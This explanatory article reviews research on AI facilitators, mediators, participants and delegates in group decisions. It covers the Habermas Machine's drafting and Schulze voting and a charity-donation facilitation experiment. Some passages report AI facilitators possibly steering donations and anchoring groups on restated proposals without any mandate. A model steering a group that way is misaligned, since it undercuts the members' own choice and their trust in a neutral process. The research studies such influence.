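# AI Mediators, Participants and Delegates in Human Group Decisions

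## The roles an AI can take when people decide together

In group decision-making, several people settle on one outcome for all of them, such as a budget, a hire, a verdict or a joint statement. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can now follow a group's conversation and add messages as it happens. Researchers have begun to give them several roles in groups, and an AI that summarises the discussion can affect the outcome differently from one that votes.

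*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which three strangers have five minutes in an online chat, with an AI present, to discuss how to divide a donation of real money among three charities. One charity builds homes for orphans, one protects animals and one campaigns against the wildlife trade. Each person writes down a preferred split before the chat and another after it, and the group's decision is the average of the three final splits. The exercise is a convenient test case because the AI's role can change while almost everything else stays the same.

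The organisers could have skipped the chat and averaged the opening splits. The usual case for letting people talk is that they have to give reasons, and reasons sometimes change minds. Someone who knew nothing about the orphans' charity, for example, may learn enough to move twenty points towards it. People also tend to accept a result more readily when they took part in the discussion. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) cites citizens' assemblies, where a representative sample of the public works through a contested issue. Many people regard their recommendations as more legitimate than those of an ordinary legislature. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the American rules for allocating donor kidneys. The old rules used time on the waiting list and expected extra years of life, and critics asked whether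 they discriminated against the elderly. Public consultation led to a formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups both praised, but the process took 20 years.

Group size limits discussion as strictly as time does. Three thousand people cannot all speak in the five minutes that would be enough for three. The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma between treating everyone equally, including as many people as possible, and having them think the question through. A mass vote is equal and inclusive, but it doesn't require voters to reason with each other. A structured assembly achieves equal voices and careful thought by excluding most of the public.

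In small groups, some members talk more than others, and the group discusses what everyone already knows while facts known to only one member go unmentioned. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested this with a task in which three people choose the best of three candidates for a faculty post. Each person saw six facts about each candidate, four shared with the whole group and two that nobody else saw, so the group held ten facts per candidate and could identify the best one only by pooling them. Of 46 groups that deliberated without help, 15 (32.6%) agreed on the best candidate, about the same as if they had chosen at random. The task was designed to mislead, since each member's own information points to a different candidate, so the figure is better evidence of how discussion can fail than of how often it does.

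### Models, prompts and personas

A language model is a program that predicts what text comes next from the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to respond usefully to requests. Its output in a chat depends heavily on its prompt, the text it receives as input, which is usually a set of standing instructions plus the conversation so far. The simplest prompt in the charity experiment was a single sentence that made the model the conversation facilitator and instructed it to help the group towards an exact split. A longer one instructed the model to stay neutral, to summarise, and never to propose numbers or ideas of its own.

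A persona is an identity, value or manner given to a model by instruction, such as "egalitarian", "assertive" or "You are a medical assistant". *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reports mixed evidence on whether personas improve a model's performance. The paper focuses on roles, meaning the positions or functions that models have in a decision, and draws 17 recurring patterns of human and AI roles from 113 papers. Persona and role vary independently, so a designer can give an "egalitarian" persona to an AI that only asks questions or to one that votes, and there is no reason to expect the same effect from both.

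### Four roles in the same chat

**Facilitator.** A facilitator guides the discussion but has no vote. In the charity chat, it might summarize the three members' positions, ask the quiet one for a view, or point out that the group agreed in forty seconds without anyone giving a reason. Its aims come from whoever wrote the prompt (here the experimenters, elsewhere perhaps an employer or a software vendor), and the members did not choose them. The facilitator cannot change the result directly, because only the members' splits are averaged, but it can change what members hear just before they write those splits down.

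Designers often try to prevent that influence with rules. The prompt in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) forbids the AI to argue for or against the policy under discussion, to praise or criticise a person's stance, or even to try to make anyone less extreme. These rules are good evidence of the designer's intent but much weaker evidence of what happens in the chat. People may also challenge an AI less when someone else is present. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs who talked with an AI agent said they pushed back less than they would have liked, and more politely than they would have in private, because the other person was watching.

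**Mediator.** A mediator collects the members' views and writes a text meant to be acceptable to all of them. The three donors might never speak to each other. Each would send the mediator a paragraph, the mediator would propose a split and justify it, and they would criticise the proposal and receive a revision. The best-known such system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements of common ground. Tessler and colleagues treat this job as separate from running a live discussion, where somebody has to watch who speaks and for how long.

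The mediator's aims also come from its designer, who must decide what "acceptable to all" means. The mediator could pick the proposal with the highest total approval or the one that the least satisfied member minds least, and these rules can select different proposals from the same opinions. A mediator has no vote, but it writes the draft, which gives it more control over content than a facilitator has. Members can protect themselves by rejecting the draft.

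An **AI participant** joins the group as a member with positions of its own. For example, it might say that it favours giving half the money to the orphans, and argue for that. Its position may come from the prompt. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), one person deliberated with two language models, and the experimenters assigned each model one of two statements to defend. If the prompt doesn't assign a position, it comes from whatever leanings the model acquired in training.

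An AI participant may or may not have a vote. If it does, the charity average includes its split, so if three humans each give one charity 20% and the AI gives it 60%, the charity gets 30%. But a vote does not guarantee influence. In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) put an AI on ten committees, each with two English teachers, to rank three student essays by majority vote. The AI had equal rights to speak and vote. The teachers valued its opinion, but it remained a secondary member because it could not follow the discussion as it moved or build on what the others said. That AI was an essay-scoring network, and a hidden human operator controlled when it spoke. Current models follow a conversation far better, so they can't be judged by its clumsiness in discussion.

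A **delegate** takes part on behalf of one person. Suppose one of the three donors cannot attend and sends an AI. Its aims should come from her, through an interview, notes or her past choices. It has exactly the vote she would have had, a third of the average, and it may also persuade the other two donors. On Habermolt, a public platform run by Low and colleagues, each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and ranks proposals while the user is away, and the user can correct it afterwards. The designers specify that the agents have no perspectives of their own, but a model whose notes don't cover a topic still has to draw its answer from somewhere else.

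Good conduct therefore depends on the role. An AI delegate is doing its job when it presses hard for the orphans' charity if the absent donor cares most about orphans, but a facilitator that did the same would be failing at its job, however good the charity is.

### Budgets and shared texts

The charity task divides a fixed budget, so more for one option means less for another, and disagreement is visible in the amounts. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, studied a harsher kind of division, in which members keep what they win. Three players split 12 points, and any two of them could close a deal without the third. Players saw each opponent labeled as human or AI, and the instructions described the AI players either as independent agents or as delegates for humans, although people made every decision. In groups with both labels, players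 labeled as AI earned about £0.12 less per round than the others even in deals that all three players had accepted.

People writing a shared text, unlike people dividing a budget, have no fixed total to split and can avoid a disagreement by being vague. Two people who disagree about lowering the voting age to 16 can both sign a sentence saying that young people deserve a stronger voice, without settling anything about the voting age. Tessler and colleagues warn that a mediator seeking endorsement from a very large group may produce short, bland statements for this reason. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement and found that none was best both at representing the participants and at giving a policymaker something to draft from. But a text also leaves more room for invention than a split of 100 points, because a condition, an exception or a review date can sometimes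 give each party what it cares about most. High approval of a text is therefore hard to interpret until someone checks what the text commits its signatories to.

### Dominating, mediating or following the majority

An AI in a group might pull the others towards its own position, help them find terms they can all accept, or go along with what most of them already think. Each possibility predicts a different outcome, which researchers can check by comparing the group's result with the members' starting positions and with the AI's.

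Three donors who each give everything to a different charity produce an equal split on average, as do three donors who all wanted an equal split from the start. Because the result alone cannot tell these groups apart, researchers also compute a consensus score, which measures how closely the members' final positions agree. The score distinguishes the two groups, but it does not show whose position won.

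Suppose all three members write down the same final split: 50% for the orphans' homes, 30% for animal protection and 20% for the wildlife campaign. The table shows three ways the group could have reached this split, with the charities in the same order.

| Pattern | Members' opening splits | AI's opening split | Members' final split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 10/60/30, 20/50/30, 30/40/30 | 50/30/20 | 50/30/20 |
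| Mediation | 80/10/10, 20/60/20, 50/20/30 | 20/20/60 | 50/30/20 |
| Majority-following | 50/30/20, 50/30/20, 10/30/60 | 20/40/40, later 50/30/20 | 50/30/20 |

The group reaches perfect consensus in every row. Under dominance, no member began above 30% for the orphans, and the group settled on exactly the split the AI started with. Under mediation, the group settled on the average of the three members' opening splits, which nobody had proposed and which is far from the AI's own. Under majority-following, two members held the final split from the start, and the AI and the third member switched to it.

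A simple ratio captures part of the difference. For one charity, let *m* be the members' average opening share, *a* the AI's opening share and *r* the final share. Then

*w* = (*r* − *m*) / (*a* − *m*)

is the fraction of the distance from the members to the AI that the group travelled. For the orphans' homes, *w* is 1 in the dominance row and 0 in the mediation row. In the majority-following row it is −0.8, since the group moved away from where the AI began. The ratio also gives "out of proportion" a meaning. An AI participant with one vote in four would produce a *w* of one quarter if nobody changed their mind, so dominance by such a member means a value above that. For a facilitator with no mandate to favour any split, any consistent pull towards its own position is too much.

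Real groups show the same ambiguity. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents describe an abstract shape to one another in changing pairs over 40 rounds, and each group drifted towards a common description. Groups with 12.5% AI agents and groups with 75% reached similar levels of consensus. At 75%, the humans moved towards the agents' language significantly more than the agents moved towards theirs. At 12.5%, the agents appeared to move more than the humans, but there were only three agents and the difference was not statistically significant.

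Opening positions do not settle every case either. A facilitator states no position, so researchers have to elicit one, for instance by asking the same model beforehand how it would divide the money, and its answer may depend on how the question is worded. If the AI and the majority hold the same position, dominance and majority-following predict the same result. An experimenter can avoid this by assigning the AI a position at random. The group might also have reached the same decision without an AI, since two members often prevail over one unaided. Only a comparison with similar groups that had no AI can show steering, meaning a change in the decision caused by the AI's presence. The patterns can also combine. If an AI participant sides with two members, the third faces three voices, and three votes if the AI can vote, so following the majority can itself change how much the minority gets.

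## How AI mediators write statements a group can endorse

A mediator has no vote, so whether it serves the majority or the whole group depends on how it writes drafts and chooses between them. Suppose five people have to issue a joint statement on lowering the voting age to 16, with three in favour and two against. A mediator looks for terms that all five would accept, such as a trial in local elections followed by a review. A summary would instead report the split and each side's reasons, and it could be accurate and complete even if none of the five wanted to sign it. A persuader would start from votes at 16 and try to win over the two opponents. Averaging would return the middle of the five positions, perhaps a voting age of 17, which may be an outcome that none of them wants.

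A mediator starts from what each member has said and looks for a proposal that the members will accept by their own standards and remain free to refuse. Let *u*ᵢ(*s*) be how much member *i* agrees with a possible statement *s*. The mediator estimates *u*ᵢ for every member and uses some rule *F* to choose a statement based on those estimates. A persuader instead tries to raise *u*ᵢ for a fixed *s*. Summaries and averages use only people's initial opinions and don't take *u*ᵢ into account. Most disputes about AI mediators concern either the estimates or the choice of *F*. In practice, mediation can also persuade, because people may change their minds after reading a draft.

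### The Habermas Machine step by step

Most current work on AI mediation starts from the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). They call it a "caucus mediator", the term for a mediator who meets each party privately before proposing anything. It consists of two versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model from 2022. Chinchilla is several generations old, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current models' abilities.

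A discussion of one question takes about 15 minutes and runs as follows.

1. Each member of a group, usually of five, spends five minutes alone writing a paragraph that gives a position and the reasons for it. The average length is 65 words.
2. A version of Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements. Its developers had trained it further on statements that earlier participants rated highly.
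3. A smaller version, with 1.4 billion parameters, estimates how much each member would agree with each candidate. These scores give a predicted ranking for every member.
4. The system holds a simulated election, in which it treats the predicted rankings as votes and combines them under the Schulze rule. It repeats the process so that members have several statements to compare.
5. Members rate and rank the statements they see, and the same rule picks a winner from their real rankings.
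6. Each member privately criticises the winner. The machine then drafts revised statements from the opinions, the winner and the critiques, and again chooses among them by simulated election.
7. Members rank the revised statements, and finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The prediction in step 3 comes from a standard model of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. If *r*(*s*) is the score for statement *s*, the probability that a member prefers *s* to another statement *t* is

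*P*(*s* over *t*) = *e*^*r*(*s*) / (*e*^*r*(*s*) + *e*^*r*(*t*)).

If two statements have equal scores, a participant is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either one, and if one scores a point higher, the predicted probability that the participant prefers it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until they fit real participants' rankings.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues report that this prediction step, the simulated election, contributed most to members' endorsement of the statements. They also report that the small trained model outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model that was only prompted. Later projects have reused parts of the design. For example, Habermolt applies the same voting rule to rankings by AI delegates, and other researchers use related methods to draft AI constitutions or slates of statements.

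### The Schulze rule and the majority

The Schulze rule compares the statements in pairs and counts how many members rank each above the other. If one statement beats every other in these comparisons, it wins.

Sometimes no statement beats every other statement head to head. Suppose four of nine members rank A over B over C, three rank C over A over B, and two rank B over C over A. Then A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The rule resolves this cycle by comparing chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its narrowest victory. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, which is more than the 5 for C's direct victory over A. A's direct victory over B has a strength of 7, while the chain from B through C to A has a strength of only 5, so A wins.

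A group of five can produce a simpler and more troubling result. Suppose statement A recommends voting at 16 in all elections, statement B recommends a trial in local elections, and statement C recommends the same trial in clumsier words. Three members rank the statements A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Statement | Against A | Against B | Against C | Points (2, 1, 0) |
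|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | wins 3–2 | wins 3–2 | 6 |
| B | loses 2–3 | – | wins 5–0 | 7 |
| C | loses 2–3 | loses 0–5 | – | 2 |

A wins under the Schulze method, although two of the five members rank it last. B wins 7 to 6 under a points count that gives two points for a first place and one for a second. B looks like the one a mediator would choose, since nobody ranks it below second.

But without C, which every member ranks below B, a first place earns one point and A wins by 3 to 2. B won the earlier points count only because C, a worse copy of B, was also a candidate. That would be a serious defect in a system that generates 16 candidates at a time, many of them alike, because several near-copies could help one of them win. Under the Schulze method, A wins with or without C. Voting theorists call this property independence of clones, and Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule that had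 it.

A ranking doesn't record how strongly someone prefers one option to another. In the same example, the two members who put A last would give identical rankings whether they found it intolerable or only slightly worse than the trial. A rule that added up strengths of agreement could tell these cases apart, and an earlier version of the machine worked that way. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues object that such a sum assumes strength of feeling can be compared between people, and that it rewards those who exaggerate.

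So the Schulze rule does follow majorities. A statement that three of five members rank first wins, whatever the other two think of it. Any mediation must therefore come from elsewhere, most obviously the drafting. If every candidate statement contains a concession to the opponents, the majority's favourite does too. Divisions within the majority can also favour a compromise. If one of the three supporters of votes at 16 prefers the local trial to the full change, and both opponents do too, the trial beats the full change by 3 to 2. The critiques give the minority another chance to change the text. None of this guarantees a fair compromise, so whether the machine mediates has to be judged from the statements it produces for real groups.

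### What happened in the experiments

Tessler and colleagues recruited 5,734 adults in the UK, most of them through a crowdsourcing platform. To compare the AI with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators were trained and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the AI and one from the human mediator, with no critique stage. They preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%.

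That is a modest lead over motivated amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105. Length affected people's ratings, but the machine still led in endorsement after a statistical adjustment for length. A separate panel of 155 judges found the machine's statements clearer, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The judges' ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The article's summary page reports higher "perceived fairness" for the machine, but the nearest support in the main text is the finding about the writer's own opinion. The machine had a clearer advantage in speed, taking seconds while people took several minutes.

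In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first winner in 64% to 68% of cases. To check whether they simply liked whatever came later, after they had put in more effort, the researchers ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine received them for only some of the revisions. Members ranked the revisions based on the critiques higher than those written without them, which suggests that the content of the critiques made a difference.

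#### Agreement before and after

To measure division, the researchers asked members before and after the discussions whether they agreed with a plain position, such as "Taxes are too high". Their index is the difference between the percentages on the two sides, so a group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60. The index rose by about eight points on average. When one person in a group of five changes sides, turning a 3–2 split into 4–1, the index rises by 40 points, so the average gain equals one such change in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that reached unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

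There is good evidence that the mediation process caused people to converge, and that they didn't converge merely because they learned what the others thought. In 75 comparison groups, 372 participants read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change. The evidence that the AI caused the convergence is weaker, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won. Having a single draft meant to represent everyone may matter more than who writes it.

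#### The weight of the minority

The researchers also measured how far each statement leaned towards either side. They used a program that turns a text into 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings receive similar numbers. For each question they converted a plain "yes" and a plain "no" and drew a line between the two. Every opinion and every group statement then had a position on that line. They modelled the position *p* of a group statement as a weighted average of the members' positions,

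*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ,

with weights that add up to 1, and summed the weights of the members in the minority.

Minorities made up 29% of the members on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques, about a quarter more than their share. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first draft appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority's views. By this measure, the revised statements reflect more than the majority's views, even though the machine's voting rule would allow statements that reflect only those.

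However, the measure captures a statement's wording better than what it commits to. A statement that dwells on doubts about the maturity of 16-year-olds and then recommends giving them the vote could be placed well towards "no" on the line without conceding anything to opponents. Positions on the line also only partly matched people's own ratings, with a correlation of 0.64.

Group members tended to move towards the majority. Support for the majority position grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and support for the minority position grew in 20% to 26%. Simple conformity is an unlikely explanation, because people who read one another's opinions without a mediator could also see when they were outnumbered, yet their groups did not converge. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements also did not move further towards the majority. Tessler and colleagues infer that the content of the statements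 changed people's minds.

#### The virtual citizens' assembly

For a more realistic test, the Sortition Foundation, which recruits for citizens' assemblies, found 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions, including immigration, Brexit and the minimum wage. They did not hear from expert witnesses, as members of a full assembly normally would. Agreement within groups rose, as it had in the earlier experiments.

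Because every group discussed the same questions, the researchers could also check whether opinion across the whole assembly moved in one direction. They found some evidence that it did on five of the nine questions, but opinion on Brexit did not move. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Support for encouraging national pride also rose, from 42% to 57%, so the changes did not all favour one political side.

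A shift like this could come from good arguments that came up in many groups, or from a slant in the model that affected all of them. The researchers found no significant link between how far a group's statements leaned towards "agree" and how many of its members moved that way. This is only weak evidence against a slant, because every group in the assembly used the machine, so there was no unmediated group for comparison. The test also measured only where statements fell between "no" and "yes", so it might miss a model that consistently explained one side's reasons more vividly.

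### Trust in the machine's objectivity

The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg questioned the results in a letter to *Science* in May 2025, which MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises. They start from the fact that different voting procedures can select different outcomes from the same opinions, as the contest between A and B above shows. They add that changing the model's parameters would also change which statements win. Pearce quotes this passage in *What if everybody argued at the same time?* This claim is also hard to deny, since the parameters determine both the drafts and the predicted votes.

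The argument also depends on the claim that participants trusted the statements as objective because they did not understand these choices. If so, they endorsed the statements partly because they believed the machine was neutral, which it isn't. Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher on the ethics of technology, raises a related worry in *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the Communications of the ACM blog, where he suggests that people who believe a statement is neutral may examine its substance less closely.

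The experiments do not settle the matter. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements, but that does not tell us what they believed about the voting rule. People could also be biased against the algorithm. In their 2026 reply to such concerns, Tessler and colleagues cite evidence that people often distrust even algorithms that outperform humans. They propose explaining the machine to its users and showing each member their predicted ranking so they can correct it. They also argue that an explicit voting rule makes the weighing of opinions transparent and adjustable. A human mediator may not be able to say what rule he used to weigh them.

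Two experiments would test the disputed premise. One would tell some groups that a person wrote a statement and tell others that an AI wrote the same statement. The other would tell half the groups that a points count would have chosen B, and ask whether they still endorse A. If support fell sharply, Cohen and Kugelberg would be right that the original endorsements rested partly on a misunderstanding. If support held up, the choice of rule would still need to be justified, but nobody could say that participants had accepted the result only because they didn't know that another rule would have chosen B.

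### Limits that the designers accept

The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues describes several ways the machine could fail outside the laboratory. The most basic is that its predictions may be less accurate for some people, such as those who write non-standard English or struggle to put a view into words. The simulated election would then miscount their votes. The members' own later vote is only a partial safeguard, because they can rank only the statements that survived the simulated election. It would help to let people inspect their predicted rankings and to have the machine ask a clarifying question when its prediction is uncertain.

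The machine also relies on people writing what they think. Rankings limit the reward for exaggerating, but a member can still misstate a position to pull the draft in one direction, and the designers do not know how often people would try. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues more broadly that deliberative approaches tend to ignore the organised factions that compete for power in politics. Tessler and colleagues concede that they don't know whether people would take part in good faith with real political stakes. The experiments could not test this, because nobody in them stood to gain or lose from the statement.

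Some members of a group can also have more at stake than others. Spang and Coeckelbergh's e-letter to *Science* is titled *A Fair Habermas Machine Should Account for Unequal Stakes*, but the Schulze rule has no way to account for them. It gives the ranking of someone who would lose a home to a new road the same weight as that of someone who would save two minutes on the way to work. An organiser could give the first person's ranking more weight, but someone would have to decide how much.

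The machine also does not check facts, so five people who share a false belief may receive a well-written statement of it. Organisers could add expert testimony or vetted briefing material, as citizens' assemblies do, or let an AI answer questions using trustworthy sources. Each remedy gives influence to whoever selects the information, and Tessler and colleagues admit that informing a discussion can easily turn into determining its result.

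When a group is very large, it is hard to verify that a statement reflects its members' opinions and that the model didn't invent some of them. For a thousand residents, the designers suggest forming a hundred groups of ten, finding a statement for each group, and then combining the statements in two further stages. People could then inspect each step.

Majority voting in stages has a known weakness, though, because it can let a minority win. If nine people sit at three tables of three, a position with four supporters can win two tables by 2 to 1 and then win the final vote among tables, even though the other five people oppose it. Statements that contain real concessions would soften this effect, but organisers would still have to assign seats carefully.

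### Humans in a secondary role

Palomo Hernández makes a more fundamental objection in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025). He argues that deliberation requires people to give one another reasons in public and to answer the reasons they receive. Users of the Habermas Machine do neither, because they write twice and evaluate statements twice, always alone, and the machine does everything in between. He concludes that participants supply material for the machine, when the machine should support an exchange between them.

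Some of his supporting arguments are weaker. He objects that an AI and its designers set the agenda, which was true of the experiments, but he grants that a group could bring its own questions. He also calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian, meaning it maximises total agreement. That fits the earlier version, which added up predicted agreement, but the 2024 machine combines rankings, so in the worked example above it would choose A however strongly the other two members felt.

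He also objects that the machine treats agreement as necessary, when deliberation can succeed without it. Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground may be a clear account of what the group agrees and disagrees about. But a vote among candidate statements always produces a winner, even if every member dislikes all of them. Mediation requires that members be free to refuse, and a minimum level of endorsement or a "none of these" option on the ballot would give them that freedom.

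Habermas himself sided with the critics. *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), a post on a blog about his work, relays a report in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that he thought the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion. Palomo Hernández explains what they probably misunderstood. Habermas asks people to argue with a willingness to reach agreement, but he does not expect them to reach it, and he regards every outcome as open to challenge. This is a reason to rename the machine, but it does not affect the experimental results.

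The criticism that AI mediation isolates participants is harder to answer. Tessler and colleagues argue that people may write more honestly in private, when they don't have to please anyone. In their surveys, most participants felt that they had influenced the result, and almost none felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But Tessler and colleagues accept that private writing gives people little chance to build trust or empathy. Sætra adds that the 2024 study did not measure how participants' attitudes to one another changed, so they may have agreed on wording without coming to respect anyone on the other side.

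Palomo Hernández also argues that people in this setting change their minds because of the machine's proposal, not because of an argument between equals. The comparison groups partly support him, since people who read a mediator's draft converged and people who read one another's own words did not. But the drafts included the other members' reasons in edited form, and drafts by human mediators seem to have had a similar effect. His complaint therefore applies to private mediation by people as well as by machines.

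One approach is to let people talk to each other between drafts. *Beyond Moderation*, from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, tests a format called Dynamic Deliberation, in which participants discuss an issue in rounds and vote between rounds on consensus statements written by an AI. It reports that participants preferred the resulting conversations and outcomes, and that the effects were strongest among those who began with the most extreme views. The AI also proposes what the group should discuss next, so it acts as a facilitator as well as a mediator and can influence the conversation before anyone votes on a draft.

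## How AI facilitators change a discussion and its result

A facilitator can affect a decision without voting or drafting the group's text, through what it repeats, whom it asks to speak and when it suggests that the group has finished. Two experiments from 2026 measured this influence. In one, AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement but may have moved donations away from one charity. In the other, a facilitator that did not have the right answer made groups much more likely to find it.

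### The charity experiment

Parisi and colleagues published the experiment behind the charity example in June 2026. It involved 879 people and $7,200 in donations. Each group held three discussions, each about three of nine charities, with a different type of facilitation each time, in random order. The organisers told everyone in advance that groups whose members agreed more would get more weight in the final division of the money, so members had a reason to settle even if they still disagreed.

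The experiment had two parts. In one, 68 groups had discussions facilitated by three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini), all given the same one-sentence prompt. In the other, 225 groups each had one discussion without an AI and two with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which followed a different strategy each time.

The summarising facilitator restated members' views, pointed out where they overlapped or clashed, and suggested what to settle next. The principles facilitator looked for six common failures, such as one member staying quiet or the group drifting off topic. Before each possible message, it had to name the failure and choose the remedy listed for it, and it was told to stay silent if unsure. It most often reported members agreeing without giving a reason (636 times), followed by members giving their own reasons without responding to each other's (380 times).

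#### How the researchers measured agreement

The main outcome was the change in the group's consensus score, here Krippendorff's alpha, which compares two kinds of disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between members' figures for the same charity, and *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between any two figures in the group, whichever charity they belong to. Suppose three members propose these splits:

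| Member | Orphans' homes | Animal protection | Wildlife campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

For the orphans' homes, the three pairs of members differ by 20, 10 and 10 points, so the squared differences are 400, 100 and 100. The squared differences are the same for animal protection and all zero for the wildlife campaign. The average is 133 over these nine pairs and 450 over all 36 pairs of figures in the table, so α = 1 − 133/450, or about 0.70. Parisi and colleagues rescale α so that its lowest possible value, −1/3, becomes 0 and perfect agreement becomes 100, which gives this group a score of 78.

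With three members and three charities, the rescaled score is the percentage of the variation among the nine figures that comes from differences between charities rather than between members. The score can therefore miss agreement on a nearly equal split. Members who propose 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34 are almost unanimous, but they score 0, the same as three members who each give everything to a different charity. The researchers also calculated simpler distances between members' splits, and neither strategy clearly beat unaided discussion on those measures.

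#### Agreement, speaking and preference

These are the averages per discussion in the part of the experiment that included unaided groups:

| | No AI | Summarising | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before (0–100) | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Agreement after (0–100) | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Messages from members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the AI | 0 | 186 | 120 |
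| Variance in members' message counts | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

Agreement rose by 29 points without an AI, 32 with the summarising facilitator and 26 with the principles facilitator. Each gain has a standard error of about two points, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance. At least half of the unaided discussions also ended in perfect agreement (the median score was 100), which left a facilitator little room to raise agreement further.

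Neither strategy made members' participation more equal. The principles facilitator reported uneven participation 277 times and nearly always chose to invite the quiet member to contribute, but the variance in message counts stayed about the same. In the part of the experiment with the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5 mini wrote 579 words per discussion, nearly six times as many as the three people combined. Participants still preferred GPT-5 mini and Gemini to Claude Haiku, which wrote the least.

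Participants also preferred discussions with a facilitator to those without. Those who had said beforehand that the allocations mattered to them were especially unlikely to prefer having no facilitator. The most common reason, mentioned 196 times across the two strategies, was that the facilitator made sure everyone was heard, though people praised the summarising facilitator more often for its recaps and the principles facilitator more often for its questions.

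Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", because the balance of speaking had not changed. That may be too strong, since a member can send the same number of messages and still get more acknowledgement. But people's ratings straight after each discussion also show no benefit. On a five-point scale, feeling heard averaged 4.5 without an AI and 4.4 with either facilitator, so the advantage appeared only when people looked back and compared the discussions. The paper also reports greater trust in the process with an AI, but its questionnaires contain no question about trust, and satisfaction averaged 4.5 in all three conditions.

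### Did the facilitators steer the money?

The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less in discussions with the principles facilitator than in unaided ones, and 3.8 points less with the summarising facilitator. In the comparison of models, groups with Gemini gave more to the International Fund for Animal Welfare than unaided groups did. The facilitators were not prompted to favour or oppose any charity, so if they caused these shifts, the effect was unintended.

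If every discussion had carried equal weight, the two falls together would have cost the women's fund only about $65 of the $6,281 that this part of the experiment gave away. A consistent five-point shift would move much more money in a city budget, so the reliability of the finding matters.

Parisi and colleagues designed the experiment to measure agreement, and they describe their analysis of individual charities as exploratory. Nine charities and two strategies give 18 comparisons, about one of which would pass the usual 5% test by chance. The falls for the women's fund have p-values below 0.001, which is too low for the number of comparisons to explain.

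The choice of test is a bigger concern. Each charity came up in only about 75 discussions per condition. The three members of a group that has just agreed on a split do not provide independent evidence, so a test that counted each member separately would overstate the certainty. The comparison also uses only final allocations. Groups with the principles facilitator might have been less keen on the women's fund before the discussion began. Subtracting each group's opening allocation would remove that possibility, and the researchers collected the figures to do this. The animal-welfare finding is even weaker, because the comparison of models had no unaided groups and had to use those from the other part of the experiment.

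There was no human facilitator for comparison either. A human chair who sums up a discussion also repeats only some of the proposals, and may steer the discussion as much as an AI does, or more.

#### Restated proposals as anchors

The proposed mechanism is anchoring, people's tendency to settle near a number they have recently seen. A facilitator that restates an outlying proposal makes it more prominent and perhaps more respectable, and the group then negotiates around it.

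One transcript shows how this could happen. Two of the three participants, who appeared under animal names, began by sharing their splits. Bear proposed 40% for each of two animal charities and 20% for orphans. Alligator had put 50% on each animal charity and nothing on orphans, but offered to change. Gemini repeated both splits. Bear then said that 50/50/0 would be fine too, and Gemini put it to the group as a proposal. All three had accepted it within 90 seconds of Alligator first mentioning it. Gemini did ask twice whether anyone wanted to make a case for the orphans, and the group might well have reached the same split without it, since all three favoured animals from the start.

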